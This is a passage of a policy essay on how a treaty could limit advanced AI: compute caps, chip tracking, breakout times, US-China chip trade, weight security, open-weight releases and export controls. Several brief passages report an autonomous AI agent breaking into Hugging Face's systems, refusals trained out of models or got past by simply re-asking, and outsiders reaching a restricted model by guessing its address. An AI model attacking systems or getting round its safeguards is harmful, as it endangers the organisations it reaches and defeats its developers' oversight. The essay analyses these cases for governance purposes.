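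A dangerous site could draw less power than many factories. If 100,000 H100s need 150 megawatts, 5,000 would need about 7.5 megawatts, and they would finish a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in six days.

Tracking chips can be as simple as having inspectors count them in each declared data center, install cameras and check that none leaves. A remote method measures how quickly a chip replies to messages from trusted servers in several cities. The chip signs each reply with a secret key, and the delay sets an upper limit on its distance from the server. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,000 kilometers away. But if a state extracts the key, another device can answer in the chip's place. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) draws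 on Nvidia's development of its own location software and on a Chip Security Act that a committee of the US House of Representatives passed in March 2026.

The chips already in use are harder to track because nobody recorded where they all went. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's stock, so it would remain even if new production soon dwarfed them, as some people expect. Ten thousand unmonitored H100s could complete a run at MIRI's cap in three days, even if ten million others were monitored. The drafters would not rely on owners to come forward, since China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. They would combine sales records, power data, whistleblowers, intelligence and inspections at short notice. An intelligence service might find most of the chips this way but still fail to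 convince a suspicious rival that it had found enough of them.

### Training across several sites

Distributed training, in which chips at different sites work on one model, weakens any rule that treats each building separately. In ordinary training, each chip processes its own share of the text, and after each step the chips combine the weight changes they computed. For the hypothetical model, one set of changes fills about two terabytes, so developers put the chips close together and connect them with very fast cables.

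Researchers have found ways to send less data between chips during training. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before exchanging results with the others. The start-up Prime Intellect used a version of it in 2024 to train a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. By the rule of six FLOP per weight per token, that run took 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. In early 2026, a project named Covenant-72B trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens, also over the ordinary internet. By the same rule, that run took nearly 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

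These runs are tiny by the industry's standards. The larger one used less than a six-hundredth of the computation in the invented frontier model. Yet it reached about half of MIRI's cap, and its organizers lacked the private fiber-optic network that a government could use. Google, which has such a network, had already gone further in 2023, when it trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers. Distance between chips therefore no longer rules out a large run, though it still makes one slower and more awkward.

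An agreement has to account for training spread across many sites, even if it is awkward. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to keep using a few big sites as long as large runs are legal, and to spread out only if an agreement forbids them. They give 5,000 chips as an example of a site that could join others in a forbidden run. Twenty such sites would have as many chips as the 100,000-chip data center that satellites could see. A hundred of MIRI's small clusters would hold 1,600 H100s and cost some $50 million. Together they could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 18 days, or in five weeks if slow connections halved their efficiency. Each owner would be within the chip limit, and only the joint run would break the rules.

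One remedy is to limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest blocks of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each block and very slow links to the outside. A block of H100s running the invented model could write about 25,000 tokens a second, or about 100 kilobytes of text. If the outside link were limited to that rate, sending out two terabytes of weight changes would take more than seven months. The block could still answer questions, but it would be nearly useless for training a model jointly with other blocks. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing anyone's code. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could build such blocks with small changes to existing equipment.

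Better compression would weaken the limit, as it has weakened the need for a single site. If a developer compressed the changes a hundredfold, sending them out of a block would take a little over two days, which is slow but no longer impractical if the blocks need to compare results only occasionally. The blocks could also write training text for a model elsewhere, since their connections allow text.

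### How quickly could a party break out?

If a party expels the inspectors and starts training, the others have until training finishes to persuade it to stop, impose sanctions or take harsher measures. This interval, the breakout time, depends mostly on how many chips the party still has. For the hypothetical frontier model, it ranges from under three months with 100,000 H100s to about 24 years with 1,000.

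The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran shows how such a calculation can shape a treaty. Iran kept some of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and put thousands more into storage under international seal. The American government estimated that, under this and the other limits, Iran would need about a year to make enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. After the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran gradually brought centrifuges back into use, and the time it would need fell to weeks.

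Like the centrifuges that kept running, monitored chips do useful work, and their owner can quickly turn them to another purpose. Scher and colleagues accept that breakout might be too fast under their plan. They estimate that if the parties dismantled the existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country might take a decade or more to build what it needed. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using present-day models, and they rely on good verification and firm enforcement to deter violators.

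Dismantling only the chips would cause a much shorter delay. A working factory produces a finished chip within months, so most of that decade would be spent rebuilding the factories and their suppliers. For the same reason, If Anyone Builds It would presume approval for sales of chips between parties but not for sales of chipmaking equipment. The concern is that a country could join the agreement, build a chip industry under its protection and then withdraw.

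A quota is a middle option that keeps services running on a smaller scale and lengthens a breakout from months to years, provided that no one finds much better algorithms in the meantime. If training the hypothetical model took a hundredth of the computation, a party with 10,000 H100s could finish in nine days instead of 2.4 years. A quota also has to be roughly equal on both sides. If one party could break out in three months and the other in two years, the slower one would have strong reason to fear the agreement's collapse and prepare for it in secret, and the race would continue through those preparations.

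### Chip trade as leverage for a deal

The demand for equality is one reason a deal is hard to get. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will reject any pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. They published it in October, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower frontier development. An earlier essay in Lawfare explains that second place would be hard to accept because the loser could face annihilation in a war if AI gave the winner complete military dominance.

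Chips are the obvious thing for the United States to restrict, because American companies design the best ones. Threatening to restrict them would give China more reason to accept a deal, since it would fall behind faster without one, but would not make being behind safer. If Goldstein and Salib are right about what China fears, the threat can get China to negotiate, but the terms would still have to let it close some of the gap, perhaps through equal quotas. That would be a large concession for the United States, which is ahead.

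The Chinese government also may not want American chips very much. In 2025 China's internet regulator repeatedly told companies not to buy from Nvidia, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. When Washington approved a sale the following year, Chinese firms held off at Beijing's guidance, as AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'* reports, citing Reuters. American conditions on security and military use also hindered the sale. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* finds that the hope of keeping China dependent on American technology conflicts with Beijing's drive for self-reliance, which earlier export controls had accelerated. The threat of restricting chips may therefore become less effective each time Washington uses it.

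An analyst whom Semafor interviewed in December 2025 saw it differently. He was confident that Nvidia would sell many chips to China because those of its Chinese competitor Huawei were "lousy", which he credited to export controls. Both accounts can be true, since Chinese companies may want the better chip today while their government is willing to lose a few years to stop depending on it. In that case the leverage is temporary and will be strongest before any agreement is ready to sign.

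A threat also needs a believable promise that trade will continue if the other side complies, and American politics makes that promise hard to give. Opposition to selling AI chips to China is one of the few positions that unite Democrats and Republicans, Wilkins (2026) writes in *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips to China?*, and Senator Elizabeth Warren wants Congress to put restrictions into law, which would stop a president from bargaining them away. The rule that the administration announced before the Shenzhen meeting leaves more room to bargain, since it gives the commerce secretary wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards, according to Wang (2026) in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*. In December, Rhodium Group judged in *Recursive Self-Denial* that a middle path between bargaining and strict enforcement was more likely than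 either. That path may give the United States the least leverage, because China would suffer much of the penalty for refusing even if it complied.

Threatening to cut off chips might even start the race it is meant to end. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the belief in a race takes hold. Chinese officials who read that the US plans to cut off chips until China signs could reasonably conclude that the race has begun.

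Some Americans doubt that the United States needs an agreement with China to slow AI. *America First* asks whether the United States could do it alone, on the ground that no other country can produce a frontier model, and Leicht thinks the American lead is large enough that Congress and the White House may slow AI with or without a deal. MIRI's estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months is evidence against this view, and *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) also argues that a unilateral slowdown would fail. If the United States did slow down first, it would want to keep chips from China to preserve its lead, so it could hardly offer China those same chips as a reward for joining.

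## What must be regulated to prevent misuse by criminals and terrorists?

Chip quotas and compute caps would slow a race that criminals and terrorists are not in. They need access to a capable model, and someone else has usually trained one by the time they want it. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. Running it takes at least 217 gigabytes of memory. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, calls this requirement brutal, which is true for a hobbyist, but three or four H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each are enough. At the price Scher and colleagues give for a 16-chip cluster, four chips cost about $125,000, which a single ransom could cover. The MIRI draft would let a gang own 16 of them without telling anyone.

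### Two attacks followed through the five objects

A chip quota would not have stopped the gang that locked the hospital's patient records, because the gang needed only a handful of chips and could have rented them or bought them second-hand. A register of large data centers would not have included a couple of servers in a back room. Retraining the model to stop refusing was a training run, but a very small one. Retraining the invented trillion-weight model on 100 million tokens takes 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, which is 6% of the MIRI draft's reporting threshold.

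Which rule would have stopped this attack depends on how the gang got the model. If it stole the weights, requiring better security at the developer might have prevented the theft. If it downloaded them legally, only a rule against publishing that model would have helped.

In the biological case, a few beginners trying to grow a dangerous virus ask a chatbot for help whenever something goes wrong. They need a laptop and a subscription. The chips they use are in a large, registered data center that also handles millions of other people's questions, so counting chips or metering power would not reveal them. If governments had capped compute early enough, the model might never have been built. A test before release could have shown that the model gives this kind of help. After release, only the developer is in a position to notice the group, and it can block the group's questions and investigate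 accounts that keep asking them.

If the developer did block them, the group would probably try an open model next. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can also get around its blocks. The group would still have to obtain materials and do the laboratory work, which gives suppliers and the police a chance to catch it, but none of the five objects covers those steps.

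How much the chatbot would help is uncertain. The American think tank IFP cites research in which current models clearly beat human virologists at answering written questions about laboratory procedures that had gone wrong. This is some evidence of danger, but it doesn't show that a beginner could carry out the work with the chatbot's help.

### Stolen weights

RAND (2024), an American research organization, published the standard reference on protecting weights. Its researchers interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins. They focused on weights because a thief who has them needs only two things besides, enough chips for inference and a description of the model's design, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. They then defined five security levels, each by the kind of attacker it should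 be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorist organizations and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
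| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

To prevent misuse by criminals and terrorists, an agreement should require RAND's security level 3 (SL3). It is the lowest level that protects against insiders, whom RAND's experts considered a serious risk. At SL3, a company keeps its model weights in a few central places, lets staff use them only through software that makes copying difficult, monitors for unusual access, and has two independent layers of defense in case one fails. SL5 would require eight layers and a storage network with no outside connection, and RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve it.

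By 2026 the leading companies had more or less reached the level of security needed to stop criminals. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly SL3, which leaves them vulnerable to attacks by states. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* treats SL3 as appropriate for current models because criminals might steal the weights and publish them.

Security that would probably stop any one theft may not be enough. RAND's estimates are for a single operation, and it notes that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If a company defeats 99 of every 100 serious attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63%. If the thief then posts the file online, every other criminal can get it too. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time had leaked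 permanently.

A treaty could therefore require each party to hold its developers to a minimum security standard once their models pass a danger threshold. Existing company policies provide some material for such a standard. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the safety policies of twelve developers, including Microsoft, Meta and South Korea's Naver, and lists weight security among their common elements. But companies write these policies for themselves, and RAND did not intend its security levels to be a complete, enforceable standard. IFP wants American defense and intelligence agencies to agree on guidelines with CAISI and test them in a government facility first.

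National regulators, or auditors they license, could check compliance by hiring people to attempt a break-in. Foreign inspectors would be less welcome, since anyone who studies the defenses also learns how to get past them. They are also less necessary here than for a compute cap, because a government that wants to win an AI race has a reason to let its companies exceed a cap but no obvious reason to let criminals steal from them. Failures are more likely to come from neglect, or from a country having one ambitious company and no competent regulator. The other parties to the agreement could address much of this by sharing expertise.

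Protecting a model's weights does not protect the methods used to produce them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that a valuable technique isn't contained in a single file that can be secured, and that someone can pass it to an outsider in a short conversation. Such leaks matter less when they reach criminals than when they reach states, because a gang that learns how to train a frontier model still can't afford to train one.

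### Published weights

Anyone can get an open-weight model without stealing it, because its developer has published the weights. An agreement therefore has to consider how dangerous these models are compared with closed models, whose weights companies do not release.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested models' hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Each model had five attempts at 70 tasks, some within reach of a data analyst and some that usually take a decade of security experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The institute also tested models in a simulated company network, where a complete attack had 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The network had no active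 defenders, so the result doesn't show how GLM-5.2 would do against a well-run hospital's defenses.

Other estimates differ. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with American models on hacking and general ability. *Open-weight models* collects measurements by the research group Epoch AI, including one of GLM-5.3. *How far behind are open models?* pools 17 tests, eight of which have private questions.

| Source | What it measured | Lag in months |
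|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking, models of 2025 | 6–10 |
| AISI | Hacking, models of 2026 | 4–7 |
| CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| Epoch AI | General ability, May 2026 | 4 |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability, public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability, private tests | 8–10 |

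The gap between public and private tests suggests that some open models look better than they are, perhaps because their developers trained with the public tests in mind. Even the longest estimate is under a year. But AISI's figures come from before any open model had matched the jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026, and the institute doesn't claim to know how long matching it will take.

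The lag gives defenders time to fix their systems with the best closed models before attackers can download similar ones, and defenders may need all of that time. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes from six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per release.

A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can change the filters, ban a user or withdraw the model. Once it has published the weights, it can do none of these things, because the copies are on other people's machines. Refusals that the developer trained into the model don't help much either, since anyone with the weights can train them out. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a few of the hacking tasks in AISI's tests, the testers got past the refusals just by asking again.

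Testing therefore has to come before publication. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, but CAISI didn't finish its assessment until July 8. The company was more careful with GLM-5.3, announcing on August 14 that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security firms took part. Two weeks is less than the three CAISI needed for GLM-5.2, and Z.ai alone decided what counted as passing.

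Under a treaty, a developer would have to submit any model above a threshold to independent testers and wait for their approval before publishing it. The testers should first remove the model's refusals, as an attacker would, and leave a margin for capabilities others might add later. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores at turning flaws into attacks, and its model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training on the same base model. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another group with enough skill and chips could have tried the same. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a graded version of such a duty, in which how open a release is depends on a risk assessment, but finds that developers and governments share no standard for deciding when a release is safe.

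National bodies like AISI and CAISI could do the testing. Other states would find this duty unusually easy to check, since they can download the model and test it themselves, but by then everyone else can download it too. To check before release, they would need to see or repeat the tests. Scher and Thiergart describe doing this in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved, so that the tester never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions. They doubt that current chips could withstand a determined state. Testers can more easily confirm that the developer published the same model it submitted, by comparing a digital fingerprint of the submitted file with that of the file online.

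### The argument over open weights

A rule like this would have drawbacks, and the best evidence comes from a company that was defending itself. In July 2026 Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found that an autonomous AI agent had broken into some of its systems. Its staff asked leading commercial models to analyze the attack logs, but the models refused because their filters couldn't distinguish a victim studying an attack from a criminal preparing one. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that the company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weights model, on hardware it controlled, which also kept the stolen credentials and other evidence in-house.

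Open weights also help researchers, because some kinds of safety research are possible only with access to the weights. AISI does such work itself. Suppliers also can't change or withdraw an open model at will. This began to look like a serious advantage on June 12, 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order lasted just under three weeks. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called the power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI.

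Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes an opponent, Papadatos, who answers that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware crew can. This seems right, at least for institutions like hospitals, which run old software and can't easily switch it off for repairs. A large technology company is much better able to use the same model to defend itself.

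The benefits of openness also come mostly from models that would pass a test, so researchers and small companies would lose little if developers had to withhold only the few models that give serious help with attacks. Hugging Face might have managed with a closed model from a program for vetted defenders if it had enrolled before the attack. The loss of national independence is a harder objection to answer. If the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to ten months, a threshold set at the level of today's best closed models would start to restrict open models within a year. Countries without a frontier company would then have to rent the most capable models from countries that have one.

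China would bear much of this burden, since its companies publish the strongest open models. Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, nonetheless reports that Beijing is weighing the security risks against its innovation strategy and that analysts warn regulation may change soon. Under a voluntary US framework, developers offer the government some frontier models for up to 30 days before release, but the framework reportedly leaves out open models.

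### Use through a developer's service

Most people use AI through a service, where the developer keeps the model's weights and answers requests. The developer therefore has several chances to stop an attacker. It can check who the customer is, train the model to refuse certain requests, run a separate program that blocks dangerous questions and answers, and keep records so that staff can investigate suspicious accounts. It can also release a model in stages, starting with users it trusts.

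Anthropic's Mythos is the main example of a staged release. On April 7, 2026, the company announced that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release and gave it to about 50 organizations so that they could repair important software first. The independent developer Willison (2026) agreed in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, noting that the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organizations in more than fifteen countries.

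Later versions separate the model from its safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same model. Fable, the public version, blocks or limits risky work in cybersecurity and biology, while vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos. By default, the company keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for abuse. A rule about "the model" would treat the two products alike, although only Mythos will readily help with an attack, so rules for the developer work better if they govern access.

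Restricting access also failed. A small group on Discord reached Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, with help from a member who worked for a contractor (Fortune, 2026). The group guessed the model's web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Anthropic found no sign that its core systems were affected. The weights were not taken, so the company could still shut the group out, but SL3 security for the weights is of little use when outsiders can reach the service through a supplier.

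A treaty duty on access would have to cover such suppliers, as well as software that passes requests along. When the US government restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients that blocking individual logins might not be enough, because companies had built the models into internal tools and agents that send requests automatically. To have that order lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. A treaty duty could include similar conditions.

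National regulators could inspect the records. Other parties could do some checks from outside by opening accounts and sending requests that the service should refuse. They would learn whether it refuses, but not whether the company notices a customer who spreads a harmful project over many innocent-looking questions. Refusals also wouldn't stop customers from copying the model's abilities by training another model on its answers, though that is mostly a problem with rival companies and states.

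Somebody must also decide who counts as a trusted user. Dong (2026), at Tsinghua University, complains in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that access to Mythos followed geopolitical camps more closely than safety records. He proposes independent, repeatable tests of dangerous abilities before release, but these alone would not settle who gets access. An agreement could let each party's institute nominate hospitals, banks and software maintainers for early access. The developer's government would probably insist on a veto in case the nominees included an intelligence service.

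Staged release works better against hacking than against biological attacks. A six-month head start lets a software company find flaws and release patches. Against a new virus, defenders would have to develop, make and distribute a vaccine, and IFP worries about areas where defenses can't be ready in time. Access to biological capabilities may therefore have to stay limited to vetted users permanently, and an open release after six months would remove that protection.

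### What compute caps can still do

A compute cap can close all three routes, because nobody can steal, publish or rent a model that was never trained. It works only for models that don't exist yet, so GLM-5.3 will keep running wherever people have copied it. A cap on pretraining alone would have allowed GLM-5.3, but the MIRI draft's separate limit on further training might have prevented it, depending on how much post-training Z.ai did.

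A cap at about today's frontier would have a mixed effect on misuse. Open developers would catch up, probably within a year, and defenders would lose their head start. But attackers would get few new abilities after that, and software companies could work through the flaws that models of this strength can find. Better algorithms would slowly weaken this protection, as they would with any fixed cap. A much lower cap would prevent more misuse, but it would deny everyone useful models to keep them from a few people.

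Training compute may serve better as the kind of filter that Heim and Koessler defend. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models above a compute threshold undergo outside testing for four dangers, including hacking and biological weapons, and that governments be able to block those that fail. The filter would have to count post-training compute and set a lower threshold for biological models, because a model trained on genetic sequences instead of general text can be dangerous at a small size. President Biden's revoked order set a threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold.

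## What must be regulated to keep advanced AI from states outside the agreement?

A government that joins an agreement can promise to police criminal groups under its laws, but a state outside the agreement has made no promises. It can train any model, share the results with its allies and refuse inspections without violating the agreement. The parties can regulate only what they make, sell, host or know. To keep advanced AI from non-parties, they therefore have to control something that non-parties need and cannot easily make themselves. Most proposals would control chips and the machines that make them.

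### Who controls each step

The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes the AI chip supply chain in an essay on countries that refuse to join its proposed treaty. Making the smallest transistors requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it busy.

| Step | Who does it | Share |
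|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | American companies, mostly Nvidia | The vast majority |
| Building EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | All |
| Making the processors | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% of the most advanced |
| Making high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Most |

Trade in nuclear equipment is less concentrated than the AI supply chain. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods that nuclear exporters control, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. He also cites an estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips is a state-of-the-art AI chip, so controls on these chips would not affect phones and cars.

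A state outside the agreement needs every step of the chip supply chain to make advanced processors, so the parties can hold it back by controlling one step. A country with excellent chip designers and its own memory makers still can't make leading processors efficiently without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. But because so few countries control the key steps, the agreement needs the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, and each could demand major concessions for joining.

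### Machines or finished chips?

A ban on selling chips takes effect with the first missed delivery. Belfield argues that buyers can't escape it by stockpiling, because chips improve so quickly that a stockpile is out of date within a few years or even months. A ban on selling chipmaking equipment works more slowly, because factories can keep running the machines they already have. It begins to hurt when they need to expand or move to a finer process. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, for example, but Chinese factories have made AI chips for Huawei, the country's leading designer, on older lithography machines that they bought legally.

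Banning exports of chipmaking equipment to non-parties has a longer-lasting effect than banning exports of chips. Suppose chips last five years. A non-party that imports 100,000 chips will have none of them working after five years. If it instead imports the machines for a factory that makes 100,000 chips a year, it will have 500,000 in service after five years and can maintain that number for as long as the factory runs. *If Anyone Builds It* proposes banning sales of both chips and equipment to non-parties.

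Each ban also has gaps that the other doesn't fill. Chip controls miss chips that smugglers carry over a border or that a customer rents abroad. Equipment controls miss every machine already installed, and they give the non-party a reason to build its own machines. An agreement would need the chip ban for its first few years and the equipment ban after that.

Neither ban stops a non-party from making better use of the chips it has. If training efficiency triples every year, 10,000 H100s that now need 2.4 years to train the hypothetical frontier model could, after two years, train an equally good one in just over three months. The non-party therefore catches up without importing anything if the parties have stopped at a cap, but this hardly matters if they keep advancing, because their chips and methods also improve.

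### The American rules in December 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, with help from several allies, but it has alternated between loosening and tightening the restrictions. In late 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. A year later it tightened the rules again with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The new rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

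The rule mainly targets rented computing power. A company now needs a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the site will provide "significant" computing power to firms headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in each number it handles. For an H100, that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

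At 40% utilization, 760 H100s would take 31 years to train the hypothetical frontier model, so the threshold prevents frontier training at any one site. It would not enforce a cap as low as MIRI's, because the same chips can perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 38 days.

A customer could also spread its work across many owners. By renting 750 H100s from each of 40 unrelated owners, a Chinese company would have 30,000 chips, enough to finish the frontier model in about ten months if slow connections between sites didn't delay training. The rule counts linked data centers as one, but that may not help if each owner knows only about its own small rental. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick videos and products for users. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs one of the largest such systems and also trains frontier models, so someone would have to check what the exempt chips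 are used for.

Data centers that already serve Chinese firms have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The stated penalty for not getting one is "future export restrictions". American officials can't easily take back chips that are already running in Malaysia, so their leverage is the ability to block future chip orders.

The same rule requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which the bureau considers likely places for diversion to China. American-owned companies there are exempt if the required reports are filed. The rule also makes it harder for designers in restricted countries to have their chips made in advanced factories abroad. Otherwise, a country with good designers but no advanced factory of its own could avoid the other controls by ordering chips from a foreign one.

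### How many chips get through?

Export licenses are a poor guide to what China receives. *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the bureau approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped". In July the official in charge of export controls told Congress that H200 exports had been minimal (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. Each company's American license reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

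Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H100-generation chips in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them. That is about 77,000 chips at roughly $31,000 each, the price implied by MIRI's cluster price, and less than a tenth of the number approved. A single developer with all of them could still train the hypothetical frontier model in under four months.

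Smuggling is much harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Belfield reported in 2024 that most assessments found the diversion relatively small. The middle estimate is more than the 100,000 chips in the hypothetical data center, but the range is too wide to support much of a conclusion.

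American officials have examined Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, for possible illegal diversion of Nvidia chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to blacklist the company but that the Commerce Department, whose decision it was, had not done so. Megaspeed says it complies with all export rules.

Chinese companies could use restricted chips without smuggling them by renting them abroad. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how Chinese companies trained models in data centers in places like Thailand and Malaysia. The Commerce Department had announced in 2025 that it would replace the Biden administration's worldwide licensing rule, but it took no action until November 2026. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centers that Chinese AI companies use. Each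 billion dollars buys about 32,000 chips at the price above. Because these chips did not have to enter China, even perfect customs checks at the Chinese border would not have detected them.

China's own factories are the remaining source. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, because its chips are slower and it makes fewer of them. They think export controls limit Huawei's best means of growth, and that it probably won't catch up by 2030. Huawei's output would still be large, at 100,000 H100-equivalents for every 2.5 million that Nvidia makes.

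### Does denial speed up substitutes?

Critics of export controls say that the controls create the industry they are supposed to hold back. They argue that a Chinese company that can't rely on Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, Huawei spends the money on better chips, and the United States loses both the sale and China's dependence on American chips. Nvidia and Jensen Huang did much to promote the case for selling to China, according to a former Commerce official quoted by AsiaOne.

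Some evidence supports the critics. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reports that Huawei and Cambricon are set to dominate sales of chips for AI servers in China, and cites geopolitics and the drive for self-reliance as reasons for Nvidia's retreat. James thinks Nvidia's H200 arrived too late to win the market back.

Chinese chipmakers can gain share in their home market without making more chips. Suppose Chinese companies buy 60 foreign chips for every 40 domestic ones. If the foreign supplier leaves, the domestic share rises from 40% to 100% even if Chinese factories make no more chips, and the country gets 60% less new computing power. To show that denying China chips backfires, critics would need evidence that Chinese output is higher than it would have been with free trade, by enough to make up for the lost imports. Huawei's output is a twenty-fifth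 of Nvidia's, which suggests that Chinese output has not yet risen that much.

The Chinese government also has other reasons to prefer domestic chips. In 2026, after Washington had agreed to sell H200s, it let them in only case by case, so Huawei would have had a protected market even without American controls. The controls probably made that policy more urgent and easier to justify, but it is impossible to tell from sales figures how much difference they made.

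The critics have a stronger case about the long run, and their argument applies more to chips than to equipment. A chip ban gives Chinese designers customers, while an equipment ban limits how many chips they can make for those customers. A government could accept most of the criticism and still withhold the machines while selling finished chips, so that Chinese buyers have less reason to pay for Huawei's development. But those 77,000 H200s can train models now, whereas the benefit of a weaker Huawei might come in five or ten years. Chips should therefore matter more than factories to anyone who expects dangerous AI within three years, but less to anyone who expects it in fifteen.

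### Can an agreement work without everyone?

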